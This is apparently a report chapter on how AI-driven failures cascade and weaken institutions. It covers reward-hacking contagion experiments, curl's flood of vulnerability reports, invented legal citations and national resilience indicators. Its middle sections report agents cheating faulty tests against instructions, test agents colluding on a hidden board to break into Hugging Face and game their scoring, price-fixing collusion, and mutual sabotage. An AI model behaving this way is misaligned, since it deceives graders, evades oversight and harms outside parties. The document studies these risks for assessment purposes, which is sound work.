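At R = 0.5, an initial failure leads to an average of two failures, counting itself. At R = 0.9, it leads to ten. A team that planned for 10 initial failures a week would face 20 in total at R = 0.5 and 100 at R = 0.9. Small reductions in R help most when R is close to 1. Cutting R from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the average cascade from ten failures to five, while cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the average only from two to about 1.7.

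Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of random events, about 41% of initial failures at R = 0.9 cause no others, yet the standard deviation of cascade size is 30. A month with only small cascades is therefore weak evidence that R is low. At R = 1 or above, the series has no finite sum. Some cascades still die out, but others grow until somebody stops them or no systems remain for them to reach.

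R is roughly the number of systems that each failure reaches, multiplied by the chance that each of those systems fails as a result. If an agent's output reaches six other agents and each has a 15% chance of copying an error, R is 0.9. Checks that lower that chance to 10% reduce R to 0.6 and the average cascade to 2.5 failures.

To estimate R from records, an assessor can divide the number of initial failures by the total and subtract the result from 1. If 20 of 50 failures were not caused by an earlier one, R is 0.6. However, the assessor may mistake a shared cause for spread. If two offices break down an hour apart because both installed the same faulty update, the log will look as though one failure caused the other, but cutting the link between the offices would not have prevented either.

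Errors can also build up along a chain even when no step fails outright. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles eight times in different styles and answer factual questions about each version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60%. The average loss was around 6% per rewrite, which a tester who checked only one rewrite might well accept.

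### Vaid's experiments on cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on spread among current agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. He told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

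Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models, and registered the design and predictions of each experiment beforehand. Each working session counts as one agent, so the same position in a team is counted again in each round. About 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

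An AI reviewer that read each submission approved only one cheat in 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents code that could pass it.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round but not which code the check had accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. Among the remaining agents, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

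The 44% isn't R either, because it is a rate per exposed agent, not the number of new cheats per cheater. It is also weaker evidence of causation than the team experiments, in which Vaid varied one feature of the record at a time. Nobody assigned cheating neighbours at random, and agents in later rounds were more likely both to have one and to be surrounded by failed honest attempts. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, even though they had seen no cheating. So part of what looks like contagion may be many agents reacting to the same broken test.

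Some results suggest limits on how far cheating spreads. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating did carry over within a single conversation. There, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem, compared with 32% of those who had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

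Warnings worked too, if they came in time. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held the cheating rate to 12%, compared with 30% without them. In a team experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the record didn't mark the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% when it did. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that agents pass on by persuasion, likewise found that the ideas didn't spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about them.

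The choice of model made the largest difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but this is not enough to conclude that it is immune. As Vaid points out, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The paper also found that agents built on small open-weight models could induce cheating in stronger closed ones, so a weak agent can affect a team beyond the work it does itself.

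### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluation group, and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to do so mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could trick it.

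In this case, the agents' failures had a shared cause and also spread between agents. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, much like the problems with a faulty test in Vaid's experiments. The agents were also very similar. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, a single internal model was the main one involved, and another accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. That alone would make agents try the same things, but they also shared methods and divided up the work. Together they reached milestones that METR thinks they could not have reached separately.

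It is hard to say how much of the attack came from spread. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* observes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat, so it may have attracted willing agents more than it converted unwilling ones. The number of agents on the board also grew partly because OpenAI launched new batches during those days, so calculating R from that growth would overestimate it.

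The 1,200 agents were only the ones that used the board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, so 700 out of 1,200 is also not the rate at which agents in general would join an attack. Anderson adds that OpenAI had deliberately switched off monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer cyber tasks. The case establishes that spread on this scale can happen without a planted cheater, but it can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

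### When no single system has failed

So far, p has been the chance that one system fails. But a group of systems can fail even when each member does what it should. Hammond and colleagues classify such failures by the agents' goals.

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one driving model to pull right for an ambulance, as in the United States, and another to pull left, as they describe the Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained models failed in 2.
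- Conflict: agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some and worse for none. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without mentioning the others. They assumed sabotage and began sabotaging each other.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete or stay separate. When Anthropic put profit-seeking agents in a market with a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they matched each other's public prices to the penny.

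Multiplying a failure rate by the number of systems would give zero failures in the ambulance case, because each driver followed its own rule correctly. Only testing the group together can reveal the problem. Fixing one problem can also worsen another, since agents that are better at cooperating may find it easier to collude. Newer models seem better at settling conflicts. In Anthropic's rewriting experiment, 98% of runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

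### From laboratory networks to deployed ones

Agents in laboratory networks are probably more alike than deployed agents, because they usually run the same model with nearly the same instructions, whereas deployed agents have different owners, tools and histories. Anthropic therefore expects more variety outside the laboratory, though still less than among people. Variety lowers R. For example, if R is 0.9 when all agents are prone to copy a cheat, and 40% of them are replaced by agents that never copy it, R falls to 0.54 and the average cascade shrinks from ten failures to about two (these figures are again invented). Vaid's tasks also could not be passed honestly, and such tasks are presumably rarer in ordinary work.

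In other respects, laboratory results may understate how easily failures spread. Vaid decided which agents could see each other's code, but the agents in the Hugging Face case made their own connections. Deployed agents may also keep shared memories for months, and attackers can design messages to spread. Failures can spread quickly even without an attacker. In a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026, reported by the technology site tbreak, 100 agents were working on mathematical conjectures when one found a flaw in the proof checker. Fake solutions spread through the remaining problems in 27 minutes, although some agents checked the fakes and warned the others.

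A laboratory value of R therefore gives an organisation reason to measure R in its own network, but it can't be assumed to apply there. The organisation can plant a harmless, recognisable error in a test copy of the network and count how many agents repeat it. If the error stops at one or two agents, the organisation has learned that this error spreads little in its network, which published experiments on other networks could not have shown.

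### When a shared model is the safer choice

When offices share a model, one repair also fixes the fault for all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that any model has a 10% chance per year of developing a serious fault. If all 1,000 offices use one model and its developer takes two days to repair a fault, the expected loss is 0.1 × 1,000 × 2 = 200 office-days a year. If ten suppliers serve 100 offices each, and each supplier takes ten days to repair a fault because it has fewer staff and fewer complaints to learn from, the expected loss is 10 × 0.1 × 100 × 10 = 1,000 office-days a year.

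The shared model's advantage comes entirely from faster repair. With equal repair times, the expected losses would be the same, but the shared model would take down 1,000 offices at once instead of 100 at a time. The choice therefore depends on which limit a society would hit first. The shared model is better if offices can fall back on paper for two days, but ten suppliers are better, even at five times the total loss, if the appeals line would collapse once more than 300 offices were down.

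This kind of repair isn't possible for downloaded open-weight models, and no repair can recall letters that the offices have already posted. A bad update spreads as quickly as a good one, which is a reason to send each update to a few offices first. Two days may be fast enough to fix a wrong deadline, but it would have been far too slow for the fake proofs.

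## Judging whether small harms are weakening institutions

The calculations so far have assumed that an institution's capacity stays the same under strain. But overworked staff fall ill or leave, and people who never get through on the phone stop trusting the office. If each wave of errors slightly lowers the appeals line's capacity, a wave as large as one it handled in January could overwhelm it in June.

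### How small disruptions could end in collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that this kind of weakening could contribute to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Most writing on existential risk from AI describes a sudden disaster, but her "accumulative hypothesis" is that one could also develop in steps.

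1. AI systems cause local disruptions, such as trading errors or leaks of personal data, none of them catastrophic.
2. The disruptions spread between parts of society that depend on one another. Kasirzadeh concentrates on the economy, politics and the military.
3. The disruptions reinforce each other, and society gets worse at correcting them. It loses resilience, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the damage.
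4. A trigger arrives that a healthier society would have withstood.
5. Failures cascade, and society cannot recover.

The argument depends most on the third step. If institutions recovered fully after every disruption, small harms would be a continuing problem but would not bring collapse any closer.

Kasirzadeh contrasts her own view with a "decisive" view, in which one superintelligent system with the wrong goal takes over computers, factories and power grids faster than anyone can stop it. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom she quotes, reserves "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of events that are bad only in total. Part of this disagreement is about words, since Ord could count the final trigger as the decisive event. But it also affects what governments should do. Kasirzadeh argues that decisive risks call for central control of advanced AI, much like nuclear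 non-proliferation, while accumulative risks call for many sector regulators that share data on how damage is building up.

She illustrates her hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In the scenario, fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, distrustful citizens riot, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

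The scenario illustrates her fourth step poorly, because a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids would be a disaster even for a healthy society. That makes it hard to tell how much the earlier weakening of institutions contributed.

### Objections to the accumulative hypothesis

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it doesn't show that the collapse would be permanent. Most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and supplies.

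The other objection is that nobody could track so many small effects, so the hypothesis has little practical use. She agrees that the effects are complex and replies that this calls for monitoring and simulation, but she doesn't explain how to locate the thresholds or which early signals would show that one is near. Until somebody can do that, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because a society that is still functioning may be resilient or may not have reached its threshold yet.

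Jedlička (2026) makes a sharper criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that in Kasirzadeh's account, feedback only makes things worse, and people watch their society slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. History suggests that people do resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win limits on the use of AI.

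Jedlička slightly overstates the first point, because Kasirzadeh's diagram of rising risk includes temporary recoveries. But Kasirzadeh assumes, without giving evidence, that these recoveries won't be enough. Opposition wouldn't necessarily make society safer. Jedlička himself expects that some of the worst disruption could come from conflict over AI, including conflict over what people merely expect it to do.

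The early steps of the hypothesis are the best supported. Local disruptions happen, and some spread. An assessor can measure whether they leave an institution weaker, at least for one institution at a time. No one has proved that weakened institutions lead to irreversible collapse.

Standard risk assessments are likely to miss interactions between minor failures. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) distinguishes linear risks, such as the release of a pathogen, from non-linear ones, in which minor failures interact in ways nobody foresaw. For non-linear risks, he recommends methods such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for unsafe interactions between parts as well as broken parts.

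### Institutions that work but need people less

An institution can also become worse for people while working better than ever. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that people influence institutions both explicitly, through votes, strikes and purchases, and implicitly, because institutions have always needed their work, taxes and cooperation. A government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and employed, and human police officers can refuse an order.

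If AI does the work, that second kind of influence fades, even if everyone can still vote. Competition pushes firms and governments in this direction, since those that keep people in charge of every decision may lose to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources and tend to be less answerable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, though it was a democracy before it found oil and still taxes its citizens heavily.

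Kulveit and colleagues argue that harmful influence can spread from one part of society to healthier parts that might have corrected it, as when companies use their profits to lobby for weaker rules. Remedies can also shift the problem. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people from poverty, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

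Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume AI will be rolled out in much the same way everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States regulate it very differently. If he is right, some countries could keep people in charge for longer and give the others an example to copy. Kulveit and colleagues would presumably answer that those countries would face competitive pressure to give up human control.

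This kind of harm is hard to assess because the usual indicators improve. Suppose a benefits office hands all its claims to an AI system and its backlog disappears. The office looks healthier by Kasirzadeh's reasoning, since it has spare capacity for the next shock. But if the last official who knew how to decide a claim has retired, nobody can judge whether the system's decisions are right, and the office can't easily go back to having people decide claims.

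*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a useful test for permanent disempowerment, which requires that people have lost meaningful influence and have permanently lost any realistic means of regaining it. In an office that uses AI to decide claims, an assessor could therefore check how often officials overturn the system's decisions and how long the office would need to resume deciding claims by hand. For whole economies, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money AI spends unsupervised, and AI's share of output. The existing baseline is labour's share of American output, which has stayed at around 60% for over a century.

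### Harm from repeated use

Changes in individual users are even harder to see. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule. But over many conversations, the chatbot may learn which explanations the user accepts, and the user may find other views harder to consider.

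The failure to look for harms that depend on a history of use has been called "trajectory neglect". Safety tests examine individual answers, and public debate concentrates on vivid disasters, so these harms get less attention than they may deserve. Their cause is also hard to establish, because loneliness, for example, may lead a person to use a chatbot more rather than result from that use.

Research on social media provides some evidence for the mechanism. In one study that Li and colleagues cite, people who received approval for expressing moral outrage online were more likely to express it again. Another found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and weak or absent for the rest. Averages can hide such differences. For example, if 100 of 1,000 users became five points lonelier on some scale and another 100 became five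 points less lonely, the average would not change.

Li and colleagues present these as mechanisms to test and don't assume that repeated use is harmful. For example, people who use AI companions report feeling less lonely for a while afterwards. To find out what happens later, researchers would need to follow the same users for months and compare them with similar people who use AI less.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) identifies a related gap in launch tests. A developer may confirm that no single answer can do much harm, but that harm depends on how readily the user acts on the answer, which can change with use. Such changes could also affect institutions. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, suggests that people who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, even if the work they produce with it drifts away from human values.

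### How overload works

Overload is the easiest kind of weakening to observe, because it leaves a backlog that anyone can count. Suppose an office can handle 100 cases a week. In the simplest model of a queue, cases arrive at random, the time each one needs varies at random, and one team takes them in order. If L cases are in the office on average, a new one has to wait for those and then for its own turn, so its average time there, in weeks, is

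W = (L + 1) / 100

The average number of cases present is also the number that arrive each week multiplied by how long each stays, so L = arrivals × W. Putting this into the first equation gives

W = 1 / (100 − arrivals)

| Arrivals per week | Average time in the office | Average number of cases there | Time to clear 50 extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks (two working hours) | 4 | 2.5 weeks |
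| 95 | 0.2 weeks (one working day) | 19 | 10 weeks |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 | 50 weeks |
| 101 | Keeps growing | Grows by about 1 a week | Never |

The rise from 95 to 99 arrivals is only about 4%, but it makes the average time five times as long. A manager who has seen arrivals go from 80 to 95 without much trouble could easily assume that another four would make little difference. The change at the limit itself is also gradual. With 101 arrivals a week, the office is past its absorptive capacity, but the backlog grows by only about eight in two months.

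Capacity can also fall while arrivals stay the same. If 90 cases arrive each week and each starts to take 10% longer to handle, capacity drops from 100 cases a week to about 91, and the average time from arrival to completion rises from half a working day to more than a week.

Losing staff has the same effect, and this is how overload can produce Kasirzadeh's third step. If 20 people each handle five cases a week and 95 cases arrive, one resignation cuts capacity to 95 and leaves the office with nothing to spare. The remaining staff come under more pressure, and if a second person leaves because of it, the backlog grows by about five cases a week. The original pressure may have lasted only a month, but the office can't recover until it hires somebody.

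Real queues rarely grow forever, because staff work overtime, managers turn cases away and applicants give up. An assessor should count these as signs of overload too, especially applicants giving up, because that shortens the queue without undoing the harm to them.

### Vulnerability reports to curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, frequently publishes accounts of its workload. A seven-member security team checks reports from outsiders who think they have found a security flaw, and in September 2025 it was receiving three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

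At first, the problem was false reports written by AI. The project paid up to $10,000 for a critical flaw, which gave people a reason to submit reports on the chance of being paid. LWN, a news site about free software, reported Stenberg's estimate that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. The project stopped paying rewards at the start of February 2026.

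The workload then grew even though the reports improved. Stenberg (2026) explains in *ignore the slop* that false reports have practically disappeared since spring 2026, but accurate ones now arrive in large numbers, and AI has had a part in all of them in recent months. The team can close a false report once someone spots the mistake, while a real flaw needs a patch, a severity rating and a public notice. In the queue model, arrivals rose and capacity fell at the same time.

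About ten new reports arrived each day during one stretch in October, according to Stenberg's regular email, *Daniel's week*, of 24 October 2026. At the previous autumn's rate, that many reports would have taken nearly three weeks to arrive. In May the project had forecast up to 55 published flaws for the year. By mid-September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to the 18 September email.

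Finding possible software flaws is now far cheaper than checking them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, quotes an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting repairs.

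Security reports first took time away from other work. In *Daniel's week* of 5 June 2026, Stenberg apologised that they had kept him from merging more of the changes contributors had submitted. The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) reports that the maintainers felt rested within days, and that the project's ordinary queues grew during the break but later returned to normal. Stenberg didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, though he doubted it.

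The break restored the team but did not reduce the number of reports afterwards. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) writes that all the key maintainers were overloaded again by October. From 26 October, the project required people to report minor flaws in public, so that more volunteers could help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, and that it doesn't reduce the work on each report. The project also limited each contributor to two open proposals for changes at a time.

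The curl project seems to be keeping up with new security reports but not reducing its backlog. In the third week of November it received only eight reports, and the team confirmed none of them as a vulnerability, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026. But earlier that month, Anthropic's free scanning service had sent it 45 findings in a single email, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. Another 25 arrived in the first week of December, and the team put off looking at them until after its next release, according to *Daniel's week* of 5 December 2026. At that point 19 confirmed flaws were awaiting publication, about as many as in September, although the project had published 24 in October.

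The project's capacity may also grow. More than 200 people had contributed code by late November, a record for one year, and many had help from AI. Reviewing their work takes up maintainers' time now, but some of the contributors may later help with maintenance.

One member of the security team stepped down in October, and the maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, will stop in April 2027. *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026 reports both events but gives no reason for either, so neither is evidence that overload drove people out.

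Most of the reports that overloaded curl were useful, and fixing the flaws they identified makes curl's users safer. An assessor who looked only for harmful inputs would have missed the problem. Stenberg, who leads curl, lists more than 25 other projects with a similar load, including Firefox and the Linux kernel. Curl has paid staff and Stenberg publishes its figures, so small projects that nobody writes about may be doing worse.

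### Invented citations and a flood of papers

The recorded load on courts is much smaller. Matthew Lee, a barrister, keeps a list of British cases in which somebody appears to have cited rulings that an AI system invented. His *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (2026) lists 76 confirmed or suspected cases as of 3 September, and his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 as of 28 October, an increase of about three a week. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. The two totals differ partly because Lee's is a running total for the whole United Kingdom and includes suspected cases.

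Either number is tiny for courts that handle more than a million cases a year. The larger burden may fall on cases where nothing is wrong, because a judge who can no longer trust citations has to look up every one. In the queue model, even 10% more work per case can cause long delays in a court already close to its limit.

Courts have responded with warnings and penalties. A federal judge in Massachusetts barred a lawyer from a case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. In an English assault case, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. The Court of Appeal condemned the practice but dismissed the offender's challenge to his sentence. Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes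 that people who represent themselves also submit invented material. Penalties probably work less well on them, since they have no licence to lose and many can't afford a lawyer who would check their work.

These counts can't show whether the courts are recovering because, like other incident lists, they also grow when detection improves. The same is true of the international database that tracks court decisions, profiled in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Whether AI is leading people to file more lawsuits matters more for overload, but that is hard to prove, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*.

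Scientific publishing has a clearer case of overload. In October 2025 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, announced that it would take computer science review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and said that language models had made such papers quick to write. The rule protects arXiv's moderators but sends authors to journals and conferences, whose reviewers are also mostly unpaid volunteers. An assessor who measured only arXiv's backlog could therefore conclude that the overload had eased when the work had moved to other reviewers.

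### When AI searches for loopholes

Overload can also affect the people who write the rules. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that AI will find loopholes in laws much as it finds flaws in software. He uses "hack" to mean anything a system's rules allow but its designers didn't intend, including many ways of avoiding tax. An AI system could search several countries' tax codes together and find combinations that no accountant would think of.

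Laws take much longer to fix than software. The curl project normally releases a new version every eight weeks, and it cut that to six in the autumn. A legislature can take years to close a loophole, and the people who profit from it will lobby to keep it open. If AI finds loopholes faster than legislatures close them, another backlog will grow.

Curl's experience supports the part of Schneier's argument about search. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg complains that AI models try strange combinations of options that hardly anyone would use. Many of the resulting software flaws are harmless for that reason, but a strange combination of tax rules is worth money as soon as somebody finds it.

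The same kind of search can help the people who draft laws. A finance ministry could have AI look for loopholes in a bill before parliament votes on it. That wouldn't fix the laws already in force, so the danger is probably greatest in the years before governments have checked those too.

### Warning signs of a threshold

Ecologists and climate scientists have found that some systems recover more slowly from small shocks as they approach a tipping point. Similarly, an office in the queue model recovers more slowly as it nears capacity. With 80 arrivals a week, it clears 50 extra cases in two and a half weeks, but with 95 it takes ten weeks.

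Public holidays are a convenient test of an office's spare capacity because each one creates a backlog of about the same size. If the office cleared its holiday backlog in three weeks in spring but needs nine in autumn, its spare capacity has fallen by about two-thirds, even though the average waiting time might still look acceptable. Other signs of falling capacity are a backlog that keeps growing, bigger swings from week to week, and a rise in the age of the oldest case.

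All these signs can give false alarms. In the model with 95 arrivals a week, the backlog averages 19 cases, but by chance alone it is at least three times that about 5% of the time. Curl's ordinary queues grew in July because its maintainers chose to take a break. A change in how people count cases can also look like a change in load. Since curl began handling minor reports in public, Stenberg has found them harder to count.

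An assessor who watches these signs can also miss real trouble. Weekly arrivals vary so much that it would take about 11 weeks of figures to tell an average of 101 from an average of 95 with reasonable confidence, and a sudden surge may not leave that much time. Staff can hide a problem by working longer hours or by neglecting something that nobody measures, as happened in June with the changes that curl's contributors submitted. An outside shock such as a power cut may produce no early sign in an office's backlog. The backlog may even shrink when people are losing influence over an institution that works well.

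Even a fairly good warning sign is often wrong when few institutions are in trouble. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 of 100 institutions are close to failing, and that a warning sign detects 80% of those but also wrongly flags 10% of the healthy ones. It will flag four institutions in trouble and nine or ten healthy ones, so only about 30% of the alarms will be right. It is therefore sensible to respond to an alarm with an inexpensive check, such as sending an inspector to ask how many hours people are working, what they have stopped doing, and who is about to leave. The inspector should also visit a few of the institutions that weren't flagged, since one of the five in trouble is among them.

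## Assessing a country's capacity and limiting the total

An assessor can't inspect every institution in a country, so national assessments usually rely on indicators, which are figures that somebody already collects and that stand in for something harder to measure. The number of hospital beds per person, for example, gives a rough idea of how well a health service would cope with an epidemic. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrowing from research on disasters and critical infrastructure.

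### Vulnerability, coping and adaptation

Gandhi and colleagues sort their indicators into three groups. Vulnerability means background conditions that make a society more susceptible to a risk. Coping capacity means the resources for absorbing a shock, responding to it and recovering in its immediate aftermath. Adaptive capacity means longer-term policies that make future harm less likely or less severe. Their prototype covers attacks in which somebody misuses advanced AI.

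| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Internet use, share of firms that have had a cyber incident | Hospital beds per person, infant mortality, population density, presence of extremist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response teams, number of security professionals, share of organisations that install patches | Stockpiles of medicines, trained responders, disease surveillance |
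| Adaptive capacity | Training of future specialists, security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA, long-term emergency planning |

The groups overlap. A spare hospital bed is a background condition before an attack and a resource for coping during one, so a careless assessor could count it twice. Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society did nothing in response, which would have cleanly separated background conditions from coping resources, but they decided that nobody could measure it in practice.

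The prototype also leaves out loss of control over AI, because definitions of it were not developed enough, and over-reliance on AI, which was suggested as a subject for later versions. It therefore doesn't cover the slow weakening of institutions.

One proposed use of national capacity assessments is to let developers set stricter safeguards in poorly prepared countries. This could work for harms that stay near the user, but an attacker in a well-prepared country, where safeguards are looser, could still attack a hospital in a poorly prepared one.

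### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using government publications, international indices and academic studies. They chose Australia because they knew its AI policy and expected the data to be public. These are some of the figures they collected.

| Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with 10 or more staff that had a cyber incident | 30.5% | 19.5% average for OECD countries |
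| Government bodies meeting required cybersecurity practices | 15% | None given |
| Software developers on GitHub | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | 4.6 average for OECD countries |
| Disease surveillance and reporting | 82.2% | 2nd in the world |
| Oversight of research that could be misused | 50% | 2nd in the world |

The last two rows come from the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on epidemic preparedness. Gandhi and colleagues found it useful because it publishes the scores behind each total. They found no equivalent for cybersecurity, and much of the other data was old.

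Several figures are hard to interpret. The high rate of cyber incidents could mean that Australian firms suffer more attacks or that they notice more of them. The paper uses the GitHub figure as a proxy for the number of security professionals, but most programmers don't work in security. (Cihon worked at GitHub when he contributed to the paper.) The entry on emergency plans for chemical and biological attacks includes a B− from "CLAUDE", presumably Anthropic's AI model, which graded Australia against a NATO standard.

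Gandhi and colleagues didn't attempt a total score, because the trial was exploratory and meant to reveal practical problems. A total would also have required weights, which they note are hard to set when data on past shocks is sparse. Australia scored 100% for real-time disease surveillance, but 15% of its government bodies met the cybersecurity requirements. Averaging the two gives 57.5%, which doesn't accurately describe either disease surveillance or government cybersecurity.

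A more basic problem was the lack of a baseline, because nobody had defined how much resilience would be enough and Gandhi and colleagues hadn't collected figures for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which can't fill that gap because a country can rank near the top when the others are worse. Australia, for example, ranked second in the world for oversight of risky research with a score of only 50%, and it had no requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

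So the trial produced a list of possible improvements but did not reach a verdict. Australia could build up medical stockpiles and supply chains, screen purchases of dangerous materials, train people to respond to attacks that use those materials, get more government bodies to follow security rules, and fill gaps in its cyber workforce. These suggestions seem sensible even without a baseline, because a government can usually tell that it has too few trained responders without knowing the ideal number. In a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had held training for chemical or biological attacks in the previous year.

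The paper's appendix also describes an event that the indicators would have missed. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, caused a common-cause failure that disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police and media and cost the country more than A$1 billion. The trial's cyber indicators include internet use, at 97.1%, but not how many essential services depend on the same supplier. An assessor using the framework should add an indicator for this shared dependence.

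High scores don't guarantee good results either. The United States ranked first in the October 2019 Global Health Security Index and then lost more than a million people to COVID-19. The index measured laboratories, plans and staff, but was little help in predicting whether politicians would use them well or the public would cooperate.

In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) applied the framework in reverse, asking how companies that deploy AI agents affect everyone else's resilience. They looked for evidence of 16 indicators in 21 public Microsoft documents. Coverage was strongest where resilience helps sell products, as with security tools and controls on agents' identities, and weaker on emergency shutdown, compensation for people whom agents harm, and disclosure of incidents. They chose a company with unusually full documentation,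 so these gaps are stronger evidence of missing measures than they would be at most companies. But public documents can't prove that Microsoft lacks a measure, or that it carries out the ones it describes.

### Measuring the loss from a shock

Disaster researchers often represent resilience as a curve. They plot how well a service is functioning, with 100% as normal. The line falls when a shock hits and climbs as the service recovers, and the total loss is the area between the line and the normal level:

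loss = ∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt

Here Q(t) is the percentage of normal service at time t. The earthquake engineer Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed this measure in 2003, and it works for any service with a measurable output.

Suppose a cyberattack cuts a city's outpatient appointments to 60% of normal, and repairs restore five percentage points a week, so full service returns after eight weeks (all figures here are invented). Plotted over time, the lost service forms a triangle with an area of ½ × 40 × 8 = 160 percentage-point weeks, equal to 1.6 weeks without any appointments. Two such attacks a year apart would cause a total loss of 320 percentage-point weeks.

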